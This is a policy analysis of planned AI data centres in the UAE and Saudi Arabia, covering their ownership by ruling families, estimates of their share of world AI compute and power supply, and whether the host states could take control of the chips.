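# Large AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and the long-run balance of AI power

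## The campuses, their rulers and the argument about them

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, two oil-exporting Gulf monarchies, plan data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) that would rank among the largest in the world. American companies supply the chips and will run many of the machines, but the machines will be in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and members of the two ruling families chair the companies leading the work. Supporters see the projects as a way to put Gulf energy and money behind American technology. Critics see a growing share of the world's AI hardware coming under hereditary rulers whom no electorate or independent court can remove. They also doubt that any condition Washington attaches to the chips today could bind those rulers, or their heirs, in twenty years.

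### The two projects

Presidents Mohamed bin Zayed and Donald Trump unveiled the larger project, the UAE-US AI Campus, in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The plan is for 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres on ten square miles of the emirate, powered by nuclear, solar and gas, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI group, is building the campus and is to operate it with several US companies. The department said the computing was reserved for American "hyperscalers" (the few firms, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run cloud data centres across the world) and other approved cloud providers.

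Stargate UAE is only the first gigawatt of the planned 5 GW campus, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. In September 2026, Reuters put its cost at $30 billion in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, and expected the first 200 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) before the end of that year. The other 4 GW are less settled. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials were revising the plan because of the Iran war, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. The full 5 GW would be a heavy load for a small country, comparable to a quarter of current power demand according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

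Humain, the Saudi counterpart, is a company rather than a site. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched it on 12 May 2025, days before the Abu Dhabi ceremony and in the week of Trump's visit to Riyadh. The timing was good for publicity. In *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), a message now in the US government's register of foreign lobbying, the sender offers the news to someone preparing for the president's trip. Humain builds data centres, rents out computing, develops models such as the Arabic-language ALLaM, and sells applications to businesses and government bodies. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Amazon's cloud arm and Elon Musk's xAI among its partners.

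Humain aims to reach 3 GW by 2030, but single purchases are much smaller. According to Arab News, a state lender, the National Infrastructure Fund, agreed in November 2026 to finance chips with a load of about 25 MW, less than one per cent of the target. It also agreed to finance grid works that could later serve up to 1 GW.

### Compute, weights and gigawatts

"Compute" is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that AI systems need. Companies use it for training and inference. In training, they run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through many thousands of chips at once, and the software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. In inference, they run the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and the weights do not change.

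Several later disputes depend on the fact that a model's weights are a file. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) costs a fortune in chips and electricity, but the resulting weights fit on a few disks. Anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run the model, whether or not its developer agrees. Someone who takes over a data centre without the weights has the processors but must still find or train a model to run on them.

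The size of AI data centres is commonly given in gigawatts of electric power because companies keep chip counts quiet, while power stations, substations and grid permits are hard to hide. Power use gives a rough but workable estimate of the number of chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in December 2025 on a little over 200 MW. At that rate, one gigawatt would power slightly fewer than 500,000 such chips, and the whole 5 GW Abu Dhabi plan would power slightly fewer than 2.5 million. The paper puts a typical nuclear power plant at one gigawatt and says a 5 GW cluster would use more power than London does on average.

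Comparing data centres by gigawatts can mislead. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt that opens in 2029 will provide more computing power than one that opened in 2026. Some figures cover the whole site, including cooling, while others cover only the computing equipment. Announced capacity provides no computing power until it is built and running.

### Who owns the companies

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* also lists him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the company. The board also includes Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Jassem Al Zaabi. An older notice from Silver Lake, an American private equity firm with a stake in G42, identifies Al Mubarak as chief executive of Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's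 state investment companies, and Al Zaabi as chairman of the emirate's finance department.

G42's board also includes Americans, among them Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which is a minority shareholder, and Egon Durban of Silver Lake. G42 is the majority owner of Khazna, one of the region's largest data-centre operators. MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* names the minority holders as Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI. These investors can read the board papers, argue and sell their shares, but those powers do not give them control.

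The overlap between government and company posts matters more than the exact shareholdings. The UAE's national security adviser also chairs G42, so any request he made of the company would go to a board he leads. In most countries, a government that wanted something from a data-centre company would have to ask, order or sue it, and the company could refuse and go to court.

Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement involving fewer people. When Humain began, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was its chairman, the chairman of PIF, the fund that owned it, and the country's prime minister, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025). On 1 November 2026 the oil company Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain, leaving PIF with 51. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* puts Aramco's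 cash contribution for 2026 at about $2.6 billion, in addition to AI and computing assets. Abdel Azim (2026), in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, adds that Aramco intends to use Humain's machines across its own industrial operations. Aramco's shares trade in Riyadh, but the Saudi state and PIF hold nearly all of them, so Humain remains almost entirely state-owned.

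Humain is also preparing for a possible stock-market listing but has not yet set a date or size. A listing would require it to publish accounts, which would make it easier for outsiders to see what it does. Outside shareholders would gain a majority only if PIF and Aramco chose to sell one.

### How far "absolute monarchy" fits

Absolute monarchy here means hereditary rule in which no elected body or independent court can overrule or remove the ruler. Saudi Arabia fits this definition closely. Its Basic Law of 1992 keeps the throne among the descendants of the founding king. The king appoints and dismisses ministers and judges, and he also picks the members of the Consultative Council, whose role is advisory. Humain's chairman, however, is the crown prince, not the king. His father, King Salman, could legally dismiss him, and replaced two earlier crown princes, in 2015 and 2017. This is a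 weak check because it ends when the crown prince inherits the throne.

The term "absolute monarch" needs more care in the UAE, which is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. The seven rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which elects one of them president for a renewable five-year term. Its decisions on substantive matters need five votes, including Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's. On paper, therefore, the federal president is not an absolute monarch. But the ruler of Abu Dhabi has held the presidency since the federation began in 1971, and the Federal National Council, half of whose members the rulers appoint, is advisory. Within Abu Dhabi, which has the oil money and is where the campus is being built, the term fits the ruler about as well as it fits a Saudi king.

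The new building plan could slightly complicate this picture of one ruler with one campus. Two people told Reuters that officials were considering putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The country's mountains run through Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which have their own rulers, so some of the compute might stand on land ruled by another family. It is doubtful that this would limit Abu Dhabi's power at all, given how heavily the federation depends on it.

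"Unaccountable" is a looser word than "absolute". It can mean that nobody can remove a ruler, overrule him or inspect what he does. Voters cannot remove the Saudi and Emirati rulers, but relatives sometimes can. Saudi princes and clerics deposed King Saud in 1964, and in 1966 the Al Nahyan family, with British support, replaced Abu Dhabi's ruler Shakhbut with his brother Zayed, the father of both the current president and Sheikh Tahnoun. The rulers therefore answer to a small circle with its own stake in dynastic power, and nobody outside that circle can make it act. No elected legislature or independent court can overrule them. American partners see some of what happens inside the data centres, and US officials can ask to see more as a condition of selling chips, but neither country has a free press or independent parliament to do the same.

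The two best-known indices agree with this picture. Freedom House, an American organisation, gave the UAE 18 points out of 100 and Saudi Arabia 9 in the 2025 edition of its yearly survey of political rights and civil liberties, and classed both as "Not Free". V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, classes both as "closed autocracies", its label for countries without multiparty elections for either the head of government or the legislature. Neither index measures how a government would use AI, but they do show that the critics' fourth premise, set out below, does not rely on an unusual view of Gulf politics.

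### Where the argument came from

An early and widely read version of the argument appeared in June 2024, eleven months before either project had a name. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his long essay *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level in all areas, was approaching. He expected hundreds of millions of such systems to automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into about a year. He also expected companies to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and power before 2030. If both things happened, the location of the biggest clusters during that year would matter enormously, because anyone with access to them could share in the progress. A host regime might steal the model weights or seize the buildings. He therefore demanded that core AGI infrastructure be "controlled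 by America, not some dictator in the Middle East".

That conclusion depends heavily on the forecast. If progress is steadier, a seized cluster is a large asset that soon becomes outdated, and there is less reason for alarm. Aschenbrenner was also arguing for a national American effort to win a race against China, and around the time of the essay he founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Washington did not follow his advice on the Gulf. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how the forecasts have fared, Dubach notes that export controls have since loosened, but he considers the political verdict provisional because some of the essay's deadlines run to 2027–28 or beyond.

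In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed the actors he feared might use powerful AI to seize or entrench power, "in order of severity": the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He names no Gulf state. He writes that the third group poses a "lesser risk" than China because most of these countries have no company that produces frontier models, so they can run frontier AI at large scale without being able to advance it. He worries that a government could expropriate the data centres and use the AI inside them for its own ends.

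In footnote 32, Amodei grants that there are arguments for building large data centres in countries with varying systems of government, especially if companies from democracies control them, since they could help democracies compete with China. He adds that such sites pose little risk unless they are very large, but on balance he still advises caution where safeguards and the rule of law are weaker. He ranks the risk from autocracies that host these sites below the risk from democracies that lead in AI, because he weighs access to AI, existing political power and a record of repression together rather than ranking regimes by how free they are.

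Amodei has conflicting interests. OpenAI, a partner in Stargate UAE, competes directly with Anthropic, so caution about Gulf clusters hurts his rival more than it hurts him. But Anthropic has also taken Gulf money. When it announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it named MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund with a stake in Khazna, as one of the lead investors. Amodei also included AI companies on his own list and said it was awkward to do so.

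The third text is *The Compute Coalition*, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, in June 2026. They say that the United States should work with the Gulf states, and warn only against relying on them alone or too heavily. Their reasons mostly concern risks less dramatic than seizure: the Gulf states' close ties to the Chinese government, their wish to use AI for surveillance and social control, the dangers of the region, and doubts about whether it can supply enough electricity. They also say that a country with even a single-digit percentage share of the world's AI compute could hurt others if it could credibly threaten to switch it off, and compare this to the position of OPEC members in oil.

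The Carnegie paper argues for a coalition of democracies that would build data centres together, so doubts about the Gulf help its case. To its credit, it includes evidence against that case. Before adjusting for the effects of the war with Iran, its financial model ranked the UAE first of ten countries as a place to build, just ahead of the United States. The paper also concedes to the sceptics that hosting does not give a state the models on its territory, that the hardware still comes from foreign suppliers, and that a model falls behind if its developer stops updating it.

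### The argument in five premises

The three texts differ in tone and in how much they fear. The full argument that critics now make against the Gulf projects combines their points and adds one about time. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The UAE and Saudi Arabia will host a meaningful share of the world's AI compute, large enough that its use or its loss matters to other countries.
2. Hosting can become control. The state on whose territory the chips stand can get the use of them against the wishes of their owner or operator, whether by seizure, by law or by quieter pressure.
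3. Control of that much compute gives its holder AI-enabled power, over subjects at home or over other states.
4. The holder is unaccountable: no electorate, legislature or independent court can remove or overrule him.
5. The conditions that the United States attaches to the chips today will not bind him, or his successor, later.

The conclusion is that building these data centres gives rulers who are not accountable to their own people a lasting share of AI power, which later governments in Washington or elsewhere will not be able to take back.

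Premise 4 is the firmest of the five, subject to what was said above about families and federations. The other four are open to dispute, and the conclusion needs all of them to be true. If someone gives each of those four a 70 per cent chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has about a 24 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a person could find every premise likely and still think the conclusion improbable. A critic can reply that a one-in-four chance of a permanent outcome is worse than a near-certainty of one that the next chip embargo would fix. This is why the word "lasting" matters so much in the conclusion, and why premise 5 is an important part of the argument.

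The premises also depend on each other, because the amount of compute that counts as "meaningful" in premise 1 varies with the kind of leverage. Carnegie's kind is the threat to withdraw compute, for which a few per cent of the world total may be enough. Amodei's kind is a government using the machines for its own ends. That depends on the absolute size of the largest sites and whether they are running a frontier model, and a share of world compute is a poor guide to it. Someone who uses the low threshold to support premise 1 and then the frightening uses to support premise 3 has switched from the first kind of leverage to the second.

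The strongest counterargument, which disputes premises 2 and 5 together, is that the rulers will keep needing foreign chips to replace ageing ones, foreign models and engineers to keep the machines useful, and foreign arms to defend them against missiles. On this view, a ruler who broke the terms would lose these suppliers and be left with hardware that loses value every year, so nobody has to rely on the rulers' signatures or good character. This holds only if the dependence lasts as long as the data centres do and Washington is willing to cut off a partner it has spent years courting.

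## How much of the world's AI compute the Gulf will hold

Premise 1, that the two states will host a meaningful share of the world's AI compute, is a claim about a fraction:

share = Gulf AI power in use ÷ world AI power in use

Any estimate of the Gulf's share of the world's AI compute has to use Gulf and world figures for the same date and the same kind of power. Abu Dhabi plans 5 GW and Humain wants 3 GW by 2030, while all the AI chips in the world needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Dividing the combined 8 GW by 30 GW gives 27 per cent, but that compares an ambition for 2030 with an estimate for 2025, and other countries will keep building in the meantime.

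Estimating the Gulf's share of the world's AI compute starts with sorting the region's planned and existing capacity by how close it is to running. Capacity that is already running counts toward the share. Capacity under construction will probably count soon, and capacity on order may count later. Capacity that has only been announced should be given very little weight until it has a customer and a power supply.

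### What the UAE has built so far

Khazna, the data-centre operator that G42 controls, had around 300 MW running in the UAE in August 2026 and almost 370 MW more under construction and commissioning. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, gave those figures in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He expected nearly 700 MW to be live within 12 to 14 months, all of it already leased. He did not say how much of the 300 MW runs AI chips, and much of it may well be used for ordinary cloud work.

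The 370 MW presumably includes the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, but it is hard to find out whether that part is running. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala promised it for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. That quarter passed, and the date moved to the end of the year. Jasmin said in August that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed, with equipment on the roofs and installation under way inside, and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers this year. The customers' chips may not yet be working at handover.

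Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated on 23 November 2026, lists 0 MW running at the site and projects 200 MW in December. Epoch is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, partly by satellite, but its newest image of this site dates from November 2025. The 0 MW figure therefore reflects a lack of evidence that the site is running rather than recent evidence that it is idle. Three days later, The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) still described the cluster in the future tense. Most likely, the first 200 MW was close to finished in early December 2026, and no one had publicly confirmed that it was in use.

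Published figures for the size of this first phase also differ. Zawya (2026), a business news site, reported in June that officials expected 500 MW before the end of the year. Nearly everyone else, including the companies building it, gives 200 MW. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised 200 MW in 2026 out of a 1 GW cluster, and Jasmin's two buildings total 200 MW. The Zawya article also misdates Trump's May 2025 visit to 2026, so its 500 MW figure is probably a mistake too.

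Reported costs have shifted in a similar way. The National puts the whole 5 GW campus at "more than $30 billion", but Reuters gave $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, and Epoch estimates $37.9 billion for that gigawatt. At roughly Epoch's price, $30 billion would fall far short of paying for 5 GW.

The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE has named partners and a rough completion date. According to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42 expected the full gigawatt within three years, which means by about October 2028. Epoch's median estimate is January 2028. It assumes that construction starts on eight more 100 MW buildings over several months and that each takes about a year and a half, like the first two. None of the eight was visible in the November 2025 image.

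There is little to count beyond the first gigawatt. In October 2025 a G42 executive told Maccioni, a Reuters reporter, that the company was "in deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the remaining 4 GW. A year later Zanon still described everything after Stargate UAE as being on paper, and by then officials were reworking the single-campus design because of the Iranian attacks. In November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, which gives the hyperscalers another reason to hesitate.

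The UAE also has smaller projects. In December 2026 the newspaper Al Bayan reported plans for a 200 MW AI complex at Al Ain airport, due to start operating in 2028. Its developer had not yet signed a binding contract with a customer.

### What Saudi Arabia has ordered

Saudi Arabia had about 467 MW of data centres of all kinds in early 2026, more than Khazna had in operation. As with Khazna, only some of that capacity can be for AI.

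Humain's biggest recent order shows how far the kingdom's purchases fall short of its targets. In October 2026 the company and Nvidia agreed on up to 84 MW of systems with about 27,000 chips, The National reported. Installation of the first 14 MW, about 6,000 current-generation Blackwell chips, was due to start before the end of the year. The other 70 MW, about 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips, would follow from mid-2027 if the companies reach final agreements. Humain has set aside 50 MW of that for an unnamed American customer. In May 2025 the same two companies had spoken of up to 500 MW over five years.

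At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, Humain and the infrastructure company DataVolt are building 100 MW of a first phase designed for 360 MW. According to EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, the AI cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary framework agreement to take up to 50 MW there from late 2027.

Humain is nonetheless aiming for 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The October order would meet about 5 per cent of the 2027 target. Humain has other chip suppliers, so the actual gap is smaller, but still very large. Money is part of the problem. EnterpriseAM also reports that Humain wants to rely less on its shareholders and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a data-centre fund. At Epoch's price for Stargate UAE, that would pay for about 66 MW before any borrowing.

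| Status in late 2026 | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Running (data centres of every kind) | about 300 MW, Khazna only | about 467 MW |
| Under construction | almost 370 MW, Khazna only, probably including Stargate UAE's first 200 MW | 100 MW at Oxagon |
| Ordered, or agreed with named partners | the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE | up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems, 70 MW of it awaiting final agreements |
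| Announced only | 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus; 200 MW at Al Ain | the rest of 3 GW by 2030 and of 6 GW by 2034 |

The rows cannot be summed, because an order for chips may fill a hall already counted in another row. The two countries want 8 GW by about 2030, but less than half a gigawatt of that is under construction.

### From megawatts to chips

Stargate UAE's partners chose Nvidia's GB300 system, which holds 72 chips in one cabinet-sized server. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that each server draws about 140 kilowatts, according to a Reuters report carried by Merit Street Media. That is a little under 2 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt would power about 514,000 chips, slightly more than at the Abilene rate, and the first 200 MW would power about 103,000. In November 2025 Washington authorised the sale of 35,000 GB300 chips to G42 and Humain, which would draw about 68 MW. A January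 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, calls that sale modest.

The number of chips per megawatt changes with each generation. Humain's order works out at about 430 chips per megawatt for the Blackwell portion and 300 for the Vera Rubin portion. A gigawatt of the newer systems would therefore hold fewer chips, but each chip does much more computation.

To compare chip generations, Epoch converts computing capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would do the same work. It puts the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE at 253,000 H100-equivalents and the finished gigawatt at 2,021,000. The later 800 MW would therefore provide about 2,200 per megawatt, compared with 1,265 for the first 200 MW, or roughly 75 per cent more computing from the same electricity.

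The same effect can push a country's share down. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of world AI compute at around 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but only around 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Europe 2031 is a scenario project that argues for more computing in Europe, and it took the Chinese figures from Epoch's data. But gigawatts will tend to understate the Gulf's share, because its big sites will be full of new American chips.

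Chip supply could also delay the project. Epoch notes that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. The first 200 MW would use up a year's allowance. At Humain's Vera Rubin ratio, the other 800 MW would need about 240,000 more chips, or well over two more years' allowance. That would make the January 2028 date hard to meet unless Washington raises the allowance or American companies bring their own chips.

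### The share in 2026

The worldwide figure of 30 GW is Epoch AI's estimate, based on chip sales. Epoch took the number of each type of AI chip that the five largest manufacturers sold and multiplied it by the chip's rated power. It then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. The result is the power needed to run every chip at full power at the same time, about equal to New York State's peak demand. Actual use is lower, and Epoch had to extrapolate part of the last quarter of 2025.

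Without the 2.5, Abu Dhabi's 5 GW campus would seem able to hold half the world's AI compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI hardware needed "over 10 gigawatts", but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that this figure covers only the chips, before any overheads.

The world's AI compute should be well above 30 GW by the end of 2026. Europe 2031 puts current growth at around 2.2 times a year, which implies about 66 GW. If the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is running by then, it will make up 0.3 per cent of that. The share would be only about 1.5 per cent even on the wholly unrealistic assumption that all the capacity running at Khazna and in Saudi Arabia also served AI. That figure omits some Emirati operators, but most of it depends on that assumption.

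Counting in H100-equivalents raises the share, but not by enough to matter. The world had over 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it triples again, Stargate UAE's 253,000 will be about 0.6 per cent of the total.

The United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 per cent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who also estimate that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Counts of large clusters in 2025 put China's share at about 14 per cent, somewhat above the Europe 2031 figure. None of these figures is based on a full census. Epoch AI's own map of individual sites covers 44 per cent of global AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*.

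A country's share of AI compute also depends on whether it is counted by location or by owner. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including any outside the United States. At Stargate UAE, Epoch thinks G42 is the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI the user. If so, the cluster would count as Emirati by both location and owner, though an American company would use it.

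One American site is already far larger than any in the Gulf. Epoch put Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 MW in September 2026. That is nearly five times the size of Stargate UAE's first phase. By 1 December, Colossus 2 had a grid connection and a stated size of more than 1.2 GW, according to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. Skidmore cautions that nobody outside SpaceX knows how much of its Memphis capacity is running, so Gulf projects are not the only ones whose working capacity is uncertain.

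### Whether the electricity will be there

The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used about 3 TWh, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited by Zanon. Stargate UAE, at one gigawatt, would use nearly 9 TWh a year if it ran at full power all year, almost three times as much as all the country's data centres used in 2025.

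Zanon's estimate that the full campus would add a quarter to national demand may be low. It treats 5 GW as the supply to the whole site, but part of a site's supply never reaches the computers. Al Bayan reports that 200 MW from the grid will leave 160 to 170 MW for the servers at Al Ain. If the campus's 5 GW means server power, it would need about 6 GW from the grid at that ratio and add about 30 per cent to the country's consumption.

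New plants are being built to supply part of this. The state energy companies Masdar and Ewec are building a $6.1 billion project with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries, to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. It takes about five gigawatts of panels to supply one because they generate nothing at night. Ewec and another state company, Taqa, are also building a $980 million, 1 GW gas plant for data centres. Together with existing nuclear and gas plants, these projects should provide enough power for Stargate UAE.

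The remaining 4 GW would need more plants on the same scale. Supplying all 5 GW from solar and batteries would require 26 GW of panels and cost about $30 billion at the price of the Masdar project. Gas plants are far cheaper to build, but some hyperscalers have promised their investors clean power, and the UAE does not yet let companies sign their own contracts with solar farms. A network of separate sites is harder to build because each one needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling.

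Reaching 5 GW is still possible. A state that has plenty of gas and sun, and plans its power stations and data centres together, has an easier job than most. But it would be rash to count on all 5 GW by 2030, because most of the power needed beyond the first gigawatt has no identifiable source.

In Saudi Arabia, total generation matters less than getting enough power to particular places. The country generates more than 400 TWh a year, and Humain's 3 GW would use about 26 TWh at full load. In November, a state lender agreed to finance grid works that, once complete, would serve only a third of Humain's 2030 goal. By 2034, with more than 6 GW running, Humain would use the equivalent of about an eighth of today's generation, and the kingdom would need new power stations as well as new cables.

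### Three forecasts for 2030

Forecasts of the world total for 2030 differ more than threefold, and that uncertainty affects the Gulf's share at least as much as anything the Gulf does.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecast in 2025 that global AI compute would reach 435 GW by 2030. *Europe 2031* started from that work but lowered the forecast to about 370 GW in 2031. It argues that annual growth has already slowed from 3.4 times to about 2.2 times and should fall to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because the industry cannot get enough of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Dividing the 2031 figure by 1.25 gives roughly 300 GW for 2030.

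A forecast by the property consultancy JLL, cited in Tomales Bay Capital's investor memo *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), implies a much lower figure for global AI capacity. JLL expects data centres of all kinds to grow from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030. If every added gigawatt went to AI, AI's total would rise from 30 GW to about 130 GW. This looks too low, because more than a third of that growth will have happened in one year if AI capacity reaches 66 GW by the end of 2026. Still, it can be used to estimate the Gulf's share if the worldwide boom fades but the Gulf keeps building.

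| Gulf AI power in 2030 | World total 130 GW | World total 300 GW | World total 435 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW (Stargate UAE, plus Humain's 500 MW plan with Nvidia) | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 4 GW (half of the combined plan) | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 8 GW (the whole plan) | 6.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

The bottom row is generous. When the plan became public, Reuters reported only that the site would "eventually" host 5 GW, and 2030 is early for that given the evidence above. Half the plan, or about 1 per cent of the world total, is a more reasonable central guess, and the top row is far from a worst case.

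It is fair to discount the Gulf's plans but not the rest of the world's, even though projects fail everywhere, because Europe 2031 bases its world total on how many chips the factories can make, not on announcements. It argues that chip production is already close to its maximum, so chips that do not go to Abu Dhabi will go to somebody else. A failure in the Gulf would then reduce the Gulf's compute while the world total stayed about the same.

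If the world had 300 GW of AI data centre capacity, the two countries would need 15 GW to hold 5 per cent of it. That is nearly twice what they have announced for 2030, and no current plan comes near it. They could reach roughly that level if American sites had severe trouble getting power or permits and the hyperscalers quickly moved abroad.

### What would count as meaningful

A 1 to 3 per cent share of the world's AI compute seems too small to give the Gulf much leverage over other countries. If 2.7 per cent of that compute vanished in 2030, the rest of the world would replace it in about six weeks, even at the slowest growth rate in Europe 2031. Carnegie's warning about countries with a single-digit share does cover the Gulf, but the Gulf's share is at the very bottom of that range.

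Losing Stargate UAE overnight would be a small problem for the world but a serious one for OpenAI and its customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's entire fleet drew 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and had the computing capacity of 1.7 million H100s. The finished 1 GW Abu Dhabi site would have more capacity than that. OpenAI has been tripling its power every year, and if it somehow kept that up through 2027, it would have about 17 GW, of which the site would make up 6 per cent.

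The Gulf's share looks larger when the United States and China are excluded. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will hold about 5 per cent of world compute in 2031 and the remaining countries about 11 per cent. Together that is roughly 59 GW, of which 8 GW in the Gulf would be about a seventh. The UAE and Saudi Arabia account for more than a third of the gigawatt-scale plans that the project lists outside the United States, China and Europe. The Gulf could be one of very few sellers available to a government in Africa or South Asia that wants computing from neither Washington nor Beijing. On this measure premise 1 is plausible, provided that most of the plan gets built. But the chips are American and Washington decides who gets them, so this compute would be outside the United States only in location.

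The size of the largest single site is the measure that matters most for Amodei's worry about a government using the machines for its own ends. The biggest training runs need many chips close together, and Carnegie already considers 100 MW too small for frontier training. Epoch estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Stargate UAE would have about 250,000 at first and two million when complete. It would also be far larger than Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

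So a finished Stargate UAE would be a frontier-sized site by 2026 standards. But it would open in 2028 at the earliest, Colossus 2 is due to grow to 1.7 GW, and developers elsewhere will have had two more years to build. A single 5 GW campus would have put Abu Dhabi at or near the top of the list of largest sites. The network of smaller sites now under discussion probably would not, because large training runs lose efficiency when the chips are far apart. Khazna talks of individual AI clusters of up to 250 MW. Twenty of those would provide the same 5 GW and the same share of world compute, but no single cluster would match Colossus 2.

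## How hosting data centres can turn into control over them

The critics' second premise is that the host state can use the chips even if their owner or operator objects. But its ruler would rarely face a single owner. At a large data centre, one company supplies the electricity, another owns the building, a third may own the chips and a fourth runs them, while the model belongs to whoever trained it. How much the ruler could take, and how much force he would need, depends on how many of those companies already answer to him.

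### Who owns and runs each layer

| Layer | Stargate UAE | Humain | What the host state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Emirati territory; state energy companies | Saudi territory; a mainly state-owned utility | Ration, delay or cut the supply |
| Building | Khazna, which G42 controls | Humain, or a partner such as DataVolt | Enter it, close it, lock a tenant out |
| Chips | Probably G42 | Humain, for its own cloud; some tenants may bring theirs | Stop them leaving the country |
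| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain, for its own cloud | Give orders to the companies and staff present |
| Customers | OpenAI and its users, including Emirati state bodies | Saudi ministries and firms; foreign clients | Restrict who may buy |
| Model weights | OpenAI | Humain for ALLaM; outside developers for other models | Little, unless a usable copy is on site |

The rulers' control is strongest over the electricity that data centres need. As Zanon notes, state-backed bodies plan both the power supply and much of the demand. An operator that falls out with the government therefore can't switch to a rival electricity supplier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritise AI sites. Officials can use the same authority to lower a site's priority.

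Khazna is a colocation company, so it provides the hall, the power connection and the cooling, while its tenants manage the computing. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official announcement, names OpenAI and Oracle as the operators of the cluster that G42 is building. Under this arrangement, the American companies decide what the chips run, and a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun supplies the power and cooling.

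It is less clear who owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably does, and a remark by G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, supports this. Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* reports that Xiao told Bloomberg in January 2026 that G42 had its export licences and would soon receive its first advanced American chips, mainly from Nvidia, Cerebras and AMD. The article links those shipments to the first 200 MW of the campus. If that is right, OpenAI will be a tenant using chips that G42 owns.

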